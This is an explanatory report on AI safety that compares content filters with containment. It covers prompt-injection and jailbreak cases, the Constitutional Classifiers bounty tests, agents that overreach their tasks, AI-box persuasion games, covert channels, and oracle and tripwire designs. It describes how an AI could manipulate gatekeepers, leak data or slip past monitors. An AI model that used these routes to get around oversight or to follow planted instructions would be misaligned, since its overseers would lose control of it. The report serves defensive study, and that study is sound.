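# Filtering what a model sees versus containing what it can do

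## Judging content and limiting reach: the two approaches

People who build AI systems guard against harm in two broad ways. They check the content that goes into or comes out of a model and block whatever looks dangerous, or they limit what the system can reach and do, so that a bad output can do little damage. The models are mostly large language models, which answer a written request (a prompt) by predicting, piece by piece, what text should come next. When such a model only holds a conversation, nearly all the risk is in its text. But companies have turned many models into agents, which run commands, browse the web and send messages for a user, and an agent can do harm that doesn't show in the text it writes.

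*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) draws much the same distinction, between fixed rules that ordinary software enforces and defences that rely on an AI model's judgment. It argues that neither is enough alone, because the rules lack context and can make an agent less useful than it should be, while the model's judgment can be manipulated.

### Filters

A filter checks content entering or leaving a model and passes or blocks it based on what it means. It usually relies on a classifier, a trained model, often a small one, that scores content as allowed or forbidden. Because the classifier responds to meaning, it can catch a dangerous request in wording that nobody foresaw, but it can also be wrong about any single item. Blocking something harmless is a false positive, and letting something harmful through is a false negative.

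Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this trade-off in a classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent. A quick first stage, instructed to lean towards blocking, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of those in which the agent overreached. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%. The miss rates are rough because Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overreach to test on.

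The number of attempts an attacker makes matters as much as the filter's miss rate. Suppose a filter misses 5% of attacks and the misses are independent. An attacker who sends 50 different attacks then gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Real misses are not independent (rewordings of one attack often fail together, and an attacker can learn from each refusal), so the 92% figure is only a guide, but it shows why a miss rate that would be excellent against accidents can be poor against a determined attacker.

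### Containment

Containment limits what a system can reach or do. Something outside the model enforces these limits, and they hold whatever the model outputs. The usual forms are sandboxes and egress control. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts the files, tools and networks a program can reach. Egress control restricts where on the network a system may send data, often with an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and denies everything else.

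A containment rule checks the action or the destination, so it doesn't need to interpret the text. In Díaz and colleagues' example of a shopping agent, software outside the model blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. The software only compares numbers, so no argument on a web page, however persuasive, can affect the result. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that credentials such as passwords cannot leak out of a sandbox they never enter, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. Containment aims to limit the blast radius, engineers' term for the most damage a system could do if every judgment about its behaviour proved wrong.

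Containment fails when the boundary has a flaw, such as a bug in the sandbox software, or when someone misuses a route that the rules permit. Misuse is harder to prevent through engineering. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be delivering the summary its user asked for, or it may be sending the document to a thief. A rule based only on the action "send email" has to allow both or forbid both. Restrictions also make agents less useful. In the sandbox where Anthropic's chat product runs code, an agent can do very little damage, but it also can't do the many useful tasks that require access to the user's own files.

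The two approaches fail differently. A filter continually lets through some fraction of what it should stop, while a sound boundary blocks access to everything beyond it until someone finds a hole, after which it doesn't stop anything that uses that hole.

### Training

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and ignore suspicious instructions. This changes what a model tends to do, but it doesn't add a separate check or remove any of the model's access. The protection can be strong. On one benchmark of attacks against agents, Anthropic reports that roughly 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, though attackers succeeded in 5–6% of cases when they had 100 tries and could adapt.

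Anthropic groups training and classifiers together because both work by probability, but there is good reason to treat them separately. A filter is a second program with its own errors. Its operators can retune it without changing the main model, and it still runs when the main model's training has failed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how ChatGPT combines the two. Most attempts to make the assistant pass on private information fail because it has been trained to refuse. For the rest, a separate mechanism detects when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and either asks the user or blocks the transmission. However, a filter is only partly independent of the main model. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) suggests that a trick that works on the underlying model could also work on the model that guards it.

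### Three sources of harm

How useful each approach is depends heavily on whether the harm starts with the user, an outsider or the model itself.

When a chat model refuses to tell a user how to make a nerve agent, the user may try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what it was meant to refuse. For example, the user might present the request as a scene in a novel. The harm lies in the text, and the product exists to deliver text to users, so containment can do almost nothing short of withdrawing the model or the user's access to it. A filter can screen both the question and the answer, and it is the only remaining check if training fails.

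In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that a model reads, such as an email or a web page that an agent opens while looking something up for a user, and the model follows them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the attacker is a third party and the user is normally a victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep confusing the two terms. The attack can be very crude. Willison reports a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against a version of Claude that operates a desktop computer, in which a web page contained a plain request for the computer to download and launch a file called Support Tool.

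A filter can scan the page before the agent reads it and will catch many crude attacks, but more sophisticated ones look like ordinary business. OpenAI reproduces an email that reads as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and asks the assistant, among other chores, to submit an employee's name and address to an outside "compliance" system. The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI argues that recognising such a message as an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, and that the filter often lacks the context it needs. Red Hat notes that a filter must also be fast and therefore usually runs on a weaker model, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that only the main model can decode.

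Containment limits what an agent can do once it is deceived, rather than trying to prevent the deception. An agent without permission to launch downloaded programs cannot carry out Rehberger's instruction, even if it is completely deceived. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so a separate system caps how much the worker can refund.

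The remaining case has no attacker. Anthropic describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An input filter would have found nothing malicious in the request, and the command was also ordinary, so only a judgment about what the user meant could identify it as wrong. Containment does better because an agent with read-only access to the server cannot delete branches there, but it also cannot delete them when the user wants it to. Most cases seem to be like this one. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind ran a monitor over a million coding-agent tasks, and that most of the flagged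 events came from misinterpretation or overeagerness, not hostile intent.

A more capable model might overstep on purpose. AI control is safety work that assumes a model may be working against its operators, so it relies on limits and monitoring rather than the model's good intentions. Shah and Flynn write that the company treats its own agents like possible rogue employees who already have a key to the building.

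### Ideas from computer security

Security engineers met most of these difficulties long before language models existed. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the report of a panel that advised the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, so the threat was a user with legitimate access who wrote programs to reach material beyond their clearance. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

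The panel required that the mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The panel rejected GCOS III, an operating system of the day, on the third requirement because it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. A classifier can meet the first two requirements but not the third, because its behaviour depends on an enormous number of learned values and testers can only sample it. Anderson said of sampling that if a team of hired attackers fails to break a system, the only conclusion is that its security is unknown.

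Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, of which three matter most here. Least privilege gives every program and user only the authority the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless it is explicitly permitted, so a mistake usually shows up as a refusal, and somebody soon complains. If a system instead grants access except where a rule forbids it, a mistake lets someone in, perhaps unnoticed. An allowlist works by permission, while a filter that looks for forbidden content works by exclusion, so its misses may go unnoticed. The same paper defines confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring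 that it cannot release them.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write to its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing file. A user who had learned the file's name told the compiler to write debugging output there, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to specify which it was using for a given task.

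Hardy wanted to replace file names with tokens that each identify a file and carry the authority to write to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, but could not give it a token for the billing file without having one. Security engineers call such a token a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket". People who work on AI use "capability" to mean what a model is able to do. From here on, this report uses "capability" only in the AI sense, and "permission" for a program's authority to do something, such as send email.

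An agent that reads a stranger's web page while holding its user's permissions is in the same position as the compiler. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that engineers could repair the older kind of deputy but may never fully repair this one, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text with no built-in distinction between them. Blocking known bad phrases does not help much, since an attacker can keep rewording the attack. He therefore puts fixed limits on actions ahead of attempts to keep bad content out, and passes on the rule of thumb that when a model processes material from some party, its permissions should drop to that party's.

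### Borderline cases

A network allowlist is a filter in the everyday sense, since it passes some traffic and blocks the rest. It counts as containment here because it checks the address rather than the meaning of the message. Its failures also fit this category, because data leaves by a permitted route rather than through a misjudgment of content. The allowlist of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had to permit traffic to Anthropic's own servers. A security researcher showed that a malicious file could get the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic had thought of the list as a "destination filter", and afterwards concluded that allowing an address grants every function available there.

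A classifier that approves an agent's actions is harder to categorise as either filtering or containment. Anthropic has used one in its coding agent for some time, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the standard setting on several plans. Like a reference monitor, it sits between the agent and the action, and its verdict decides what the agent can reach. But it bases that verdict on an interpretation of the user's messages and the proposed command, and it goes wrong as filters do. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It is therefore best described as a filter on actions. It makes damage less likely but does not reduce the blast radius, which is the damage possible when every judgment fails. Anthropic accordingly describes it as one layer inside a sandbox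 and not a replacement for one.

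## Boxing proposals for a superintelligent AI

Boxing means keeping a powerful AI in an environment with only a few narrow channels to the outside world. Most boxing proposals concern a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an entity smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody had such a system to test, so the proposals are based on argument and very little experimental evidence.

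Boxing proposals combine containment with filtering. They contain the AI because their designers assume it may be hostile and refuse to rely on its good intentions, but each proposal also needs something, usually a person, to judge what crosses the boundary. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of this literature, describes boxing as control over what passes between the AI and people in both directions.

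### Programs that must not leak

The problem is older than AI safety. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) discussed it two years before Saltzer and Schroeder defined confinement. Suppose a customer gives confidential figures to somebody else's tax program. If the program calculates badly, the customer can point to the wrong answer and complain, but a leak to the program's owner usually leaves no sign.

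The program could save the figures in a file that its owner can read, or send the owner a message. An operating system can block both. The program could also encode the figures in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice), but does not eliminate it.

A subtler route needs only permission to read files. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. The confined program can open a file to signal 1 or leave it closed to signal 0. The owner's program then tries to open the same file for writing, and gets an error if the signal is 1. With two more files to keep the programs in step, they can pass a continuous stream of data. The confined program can also signal by varying how heavily it loads the machine, while the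 owner's program measures the slowdown. Other activity on the machine adds noise, but a suitable code makes the message reliable however small the effect, though perhaps very slow. Lampson called routes like machine load covert channels, meaning channels not intended for passing information.

Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a program keeps no memory between runs and may not call any other program, including the operating system. He considered this impractical. He proposed instead letting the program use trusted system software, which would keep the program's effect on the machine to a pattern the customer chose, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. Because that could use a lot of computing resources, he suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might cap the number of bits a covert channel could carry. All of this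 depends on listing the channels first, and Lampson doubted that anyone could do so rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity.

Lampson's program has an outside accomplice, its owner. A boxed AI may start without one, but people read its output, and the main worry in the boxing literature is that it could recruit them.

### The human gatekeeper

Around 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with people who wanted to seal an AI in hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until the programmers were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky answered that an AI much more intelligent than a human would persuade the programmers to release it, and he offered to play the AI himself to test this.

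He ran the test twice that year, playing the AI in a private text chat that had to last at least two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, would receive $10 in the first game or $20 in the second for keeping him in. Both gatekeepers let him out. Under the rules he wrote up afterwards, the AI's player may not offer real bribes, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none.

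A gatekeeper acts as an output filter but has to read and understand each message to judge it, and the message may change the gatekeeper's mind about whether to apply the rule. The AI might also offer excellent reasons for making an exception. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that it could promise to cure diseases and save people who would otherwise die within days, so every refusal would seem to cause deaths. An AI that understood human psychology well enough could work out in advance which message would persuade the gatekeeper.

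The AI-box experiments are weak evidence for this. *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* reports three more games, which Yudkowsky played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped. That makes three releases in five games, all with him playing the AI. Even if these had been independent trials on typical gatekeepers, a 95% confidence interval for the release rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers also weren't typical, since Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against advocates of boxing who couldn't imagine being persuaded, and he checked that the later players could afford to lose their money.

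The players also agreed to keep the conversations secret. Yudkowsky didn't want readers to look at the winning argument and insist that they would have resisted it. But secrecy prevents anyone from checking whether the argument would work in a laboratory. With $10 at stake, a gatekeeper might give in for a reason that a real one wouldn't have, such as wanting to make a public point about the dangers of AI. The rules gave one person sole power to release the AI and let the AI's player dictate the result of any test the gatekeeper ran. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers but left them for others to try. He called his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

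Other people have played the AI box game since Yudkowsky. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports playing both the AI and the Gatekeeper, and rewriting the rules after finding Yudkowsky's lacking. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another game in which the Gatekeeper let the AI out. These players are self-selected enthusiasts, so their games don't show how often a trained operator would give in. Yudkowsky's two losses don't show that a box would hold a superintelligent AI, since a human played the AI. If the players reported honestly, the games do show that another person's typed arguments persuaded some people to open the box after they had been sure they never would.

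In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) concluded from the games that nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence. Above a higher level, they wrote, people should take great care even when reading its log files.

### Limiting what the AI knows

In 2010 Chalmers described an ideal he called "leakproof", in which developers build the AI inside a simulated world where it can act freely without affecting ours. They watch the simulation and release the AI only if it seems benign. Because an AI has to know something about people to manipulate them, the developers don't talk to it or give it human texts, and they leave as few clues as possible that anyone designed its world.

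Chalmers concluded that a perfectly sealed simulated world would be impossible, or at least pointless. The simulation is useful only if somebody observes it, and observing it lets information out. An AI that guessed it had observers might behave in whatever way would get them to release it. He still recommended simulated worlds for early and less intelligent systems, which developers could study, slow down or leave in isolation. However, the AI can run no faster than the machine hosting its world, and simulating detailed physics takes a great deal of computing power. Developers of today's language models don't keep them from learning about our world, because they train them from the start on enormous quantities of human writing.

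In his 2014 book, Bostrom discussed a cruder method called stunting, which means running the AI on inferior hardware or giving it inferior data. The objection to stunting is that anyone who builds a superintelligence presumably wants it for its intelligence. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists it with three other methods from the book. Boxing limits the AI's sensors and actuators, incentives make it depend on rewards that people control, and tripwires shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

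A tripwire has to detect dangerous behaviour, so it can make the same mistakes as a filter. It also works only if the AI is contained, because an AI with full control of its hardware could remove it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy argue in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) that security boundaries inside the system could stop the AI from removing tripwires or learning which ones exist.

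### Containers for testing

Babcock and his co-authors agreed with sceptics that containment would not hold a superintelligence in the long run. They proposed it only for testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human ability at most mental tasks, while researchers worked on making such systems trustworthy. Without a container, researchers can find out whether an AGI is safe to test only by running a test that may be unsafe.

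The main example is an AI with no malicious intent that learns to play a Super Mario game solely for the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, which would allow them to set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in its memory. An AI that found the same trick might discover that the software passing on its score can hold a larger number, and look for another bug to exploit. If it found one, it would be running code on an ordinary server, perhaps with internet access.

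A container has to block unintended channels, which might include radio interference from the hardware or deleted files still on a disk. Babcock and colleagues also required that the AI be unable to alter its own logs, and that researchers be able to repeat a test exactly and restore the machine to a clean state afterwards. Disconnecting the computer from the network is not enough, because that protects neither the logs nor the hardware. No software at the time met all the requirements.

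"Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment" (2017) reports a search of a public database of software flaws. Every major sandboxing product examined had a critical vulnerability discovered in the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested many more would follow. The paper recommends layering several dissimilar barriers, so that one bug would not open the whole container, and adding intrusion detection that might catch an AI partway through an escape. A later section covers agents that got out of a real sandbox in 2026.

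The most technical boxing proposal, by Babcock and colleagues, still screens content. They suggest adding noise to the AI's outputs to destroy hidden messages. They also say that tripwire reports might have to leave out details of what happened, presumably because an AI could set off a tripwire to send the staff a message.

Researchers graded containment as light, medium or heavy according to how much it burdens developers. Light measures are about as much of a burden as adopting a software library, while heavy ones seriously hinder the AI's performance, development or usefulness. Nearly all the earlier proposals were heavy, and the researchers doubted that competitive AI projects would accept them.

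### Oracles

One highly restrictive measure is to build an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed this design, which they called an Oracle AI, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found that even such a narrow system is hard to control. It might bribe or blackmail its users, pretend to be benevolent, or give answers whose consequences eventually lead to its release.

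In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a physically perfect box and focused on the oracle's answers. They also assumed that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's escape, and that the oracle would give that answer if it could. They proposed two designs that they argued would be safe even then.

The low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of permitted answers that its operators have written. If the list has 1,024 answers, picking one conveys 10 bits (2^10 = 1,024), as much as ten yes-or-no answers. A page of 3,000 characters, stored at 8 bits per character, takes 24,000 bits. With only 10 bits, the AI can't compose a plea to its gatekeeper, malicious software or plans for a machine that nobody understands. People still act as the filter, but they judge the answers in advance, and the AI has no part in writing them.

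Even when an oracle chooses its answer from a list, the choice itself can do harm. If the list consists of companies whose shares might rise, and investors follow the oracle's advice, the chosen company's shares may rise for that reason alone. So the operators must be able to accept the consequences of acting on any answer in the list, which is a stricter test than finding each answer harmless to read.

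The protection also weakens with repeated use. Two 10-bit answers allow 1,048,576 combinations, and ten allow 2^100, far more than anyone could check. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle optimize only the reward for its next answer, so that it has no incentive to spread a plan over several. In their example, the operators trust no message longer than 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

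The main drawback of a low-bandwidth oracle is that it can only choose among answers people have already thought of. It could pick the most promising of 1,024 known compounds, but it couldn't design a new one or explain its choice. Babcock and colleagues accepted that limiting an AI to a small number of multiple-choice questions would stop it from talking its way out, but said that this would "severely hamper" its usefulness. Some fairly open questions do fit the format, such as Armstrong and O'Rourke's suggestion of asking which of several research projects to fund. The operators would fund the oracle's choice and a randomly selected project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one.

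Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows answers of any length and is meant to remove the motive for manipulation. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic process then compares the answer with what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer.

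Say the question concerns a quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle answers o. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't, and S is a score for accuracy such as −(F − o)². Only erasures affect the reward, so the oracle does best by giving the average value of F that it expects if an erasure happens. In that case nobody reads o, so the choice of o can't influence F. Manipulating a reader earns nothing either, because by the time anyone reads the answer the reward is already fixed at zero.

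Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle, which is trained only on predictions that are erased before anyone reads them. Their oracle was a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, where publishing a prediction changed the profit. A company that would have earned 6 without a published prediction earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6 was published (70% of its original profit plus 60% of the prediction). The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would score best by predicting 10.5, which would come true once published, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle avoids such self-fulfilling prophecies, but its published forecasts are wrong because publishing them changes the profits.

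The oracle predicts what would happen if its answer were erased before anyone read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that this is not a drawback when people ask for warnings, because they hope to prevent what the oracle predicts. In the original design, operators have to follow through on real erasures. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment after an erasure, or the oracle will have no incentive to answer well. The paper offers a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world where the AI does its planning.

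The safety argument for the counterfactual oracle also assumes that the AI pursues only this reward. If training gave it some other goal, nothing in the design would limit what it could put in a long answer. By contrast, a list of 1,024 prepared answers limits a single reply whatever the AI's goals are.

### The argument that containment is incomputable

Alfonseca and colleagues argued that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their argument relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can solve this problem for every program and input.

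1. To contain a superintelligence is to have a procedure that blocks its program when running it would harm people, and allows it otherwise.
2. Such a procedure needs a test, Harm(R, D), that correctly determines whether any program R would harm people when run on input D.
3. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful. Running T does no harm by itself, so the new program harms people if and only if T halts.
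4. Applying the Harm test to the new program would therefore reveal whether T halts on I. This would work for every T and I, which contradicts Turing's result, so no such test exists.
5. A superintelligence could run any program whatever, and at least one harmful action is open to it. Deciding whether it will do harm is therefore at least as hard as deciding this for programs in general.
6. So no procedure can contain a superintelligence.

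The third and fourth steps are sound. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the core of the proof to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The centre objects that the result concerns a procedure that must work for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no general method can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

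The fifth step is meant to close this gap. CSER replies that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions would make the AI useless for problems like epidemics and climate change, but CSER answers that the problems people care about are not arbitrary either. Neither side proves its point, and CSER concedes that a complex AI could be very hard to predict in practice, even if no theorem shows that prediction is impossible.

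The first step has a more basic problem. A procedure that examines a program, works out whether it would do harm and then passes or blocks it is a filter, and the proof shows that no such filter can be perfect. (A later section covers a separate proof about filters that screen prompts.) A box doesn't have to make that judgment. Lampson had observed that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that someone can impose when it runs. A limit of 10 bits applies equally to every program behind it, whatever the program would do. The proof itself depends on such a box. In the third step, running T is harmless because, as Alfonseca and colleagues explain, a Turing machine (the abstract computer used in the proof) is isolated from the external world.

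Total isolation doesn't count as containment under their definition, because it blocks harmless programs as well as harmful ones. They are right that it would give up the benefits of having a superintelligence. Their theorem establishes that no procedure can allow every harmless program and stop every harmful one, but it doesn't rule out a procedure that errs only by refusing harmless programs. Following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a checker could approve only programs it can prove harmless and refuse the rest. If its proofs were correct, it would never approve a harmful program, but it would have to refuse some harmless ones, perhaps including the ones people most wanted to run.

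## Constitutional Classifiers: filters around a chat model

People use chat models for their explanations, so developers can't restrict the models to a list of prepared answers, as they could with an oracle. A sandbox doesn't help either when the text itself is harmful, as in the nerve-agent example.

A developer can still judge the text, restrict who may ask, or try to remove the knowledge from the model, for example by filtering its training data (discussed in a later section). Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters around its Claude models, take the first approach and are unusually well documented.

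Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the original version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and especially on users with no expert training who could do far more damage with a model's help. Making such a weapon takes many steps, so these users would need detailed answers to nearly every question, and they couldn't tell whether the answers were right. One answer would be of little use to them. They would need a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all forbidden questions in a domain. Stopping universal jailbreaks is easier than stopping every harmful answer, so a system can pass the tests below even if it reveals some forbidden information.

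### From written rules to classifiers

The system starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and forbid. Without the list of allowed content, the classifiers would block far too much. The chemical-weapons version allows high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

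The researchers used the constitution to generate training data. They prompted a "helpful-only" model, one trained to be useful but not to refuse, to write questions in every category and then harmful and harmless answers to them. They translated and paraphrased the results and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also used the model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They added harmless material from contractors so that the classifiers would learn what ordinary requests look like. If a new threat appears, a developer can edit the constitution and generate a new training set.

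The input classifier is a language model that the researchers fine-tuned on this data to label whole prompts as harmful or harmless. They also trained it to block prompts that try to set up a code with the model, because the output classifier might miss harmful content in an encoded answer.

The output classifier has a harder job, because chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it. It gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), and if the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. To train it, the researchers took complete answers with a label y, which was 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and had the classifier predict the label from each opening stretch. For an answer of T tokens the training penalty is

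L = λ × L_text + Σ D(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here p_t is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the whole answer is harmful. D is small when p_t is close to y and grows steeply when the classifier is confidently wrong. L_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, which helps the classifier keep its general grasp of language, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Early in training, p_t was the estimate made at token t alone. The researchers gradually replaced it with the highest estimate up to that point, because the decision to stop an answer can't be reversed.

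### Testing the 2025 system

Sharma and colleagues tested two different systems, and the figures for one don't apply to the other.

One was a prototype that Anthropic built to be as hard to break as possible. Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to find flaws), to invite 405 people to attack it. About 183 took an active part over two months. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer all of them. A language model graded the answers against a list of key points drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's.

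None of the 113 reports got all ten questions answered. The researchers estimated the total effort from usage logs at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they describe it as more than 3,000 hours. Nine reports got past six questions at the half-detail standard. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues think even these scores overstate the attackers' success, because many of the best reports exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the key points.

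One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, but a filter also depends on ordinary software to block what the classifier flags.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which is far too much for a usable chat service. The result shows that a filter can withstand a lot of skilled effort to get past it if its operators accept a very high rate of false positives.

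The researchers also tested how much each part of the system contributed, using a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme. The helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because many attackers trying to get past the filters had altered the questions so much that the answers were no longer useful.

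Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate what this would mean for a real weapons project. Based on their most successful attacker, they assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and only partial information otherwise. If a project needs detailed answers at all ten of its steps, the chance of getting them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They also assumed that the steps were independent and equally hard, but in the bounty programme more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. A real attacker could also look elsewhere for any details the model didn't provide.

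The other system, meant to be practical, used smaller classifiers, a much longer list of allowed content and thresholds chosen to limit false positives. It guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The researchers attacked it with 10,000 synthetic prompts, which combined known jailbreak techniques with other ways of transforming text. According to Anthropic, 86% of these succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the guarded model. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so chemists would notice the filter more than most users. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

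The 4.4% figure is weaker evidence than the bounty programme, even though it came from a more realistic system. The researchers had generated the attacks in advance, so no attacker could study a refusal and try something else.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges.

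Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so anyone who stopped the test then would have reported that the system was unbroken. Four participants got through all eight in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic argued that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason to tell Anthropic after succeeding.

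### Reading the whole exchange

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first looked for more weaknesses in the older design. The main one was that separate classifiers judged the question and the answer, each of which could look harmless by itself. If a prompt establishes that innocent words stand for dangerous ones, the answer will look harmless without the prompt. Attackers could also split up a request and scatter the pieces through harmless material, where the input classifier missed them.

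Disguises like these also make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two of the attack formats. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that reduced accuracy even less.

The researchers' remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer, together with the prompt, as the model writes it. It needed no special training because they found that an input classifier already did this well.

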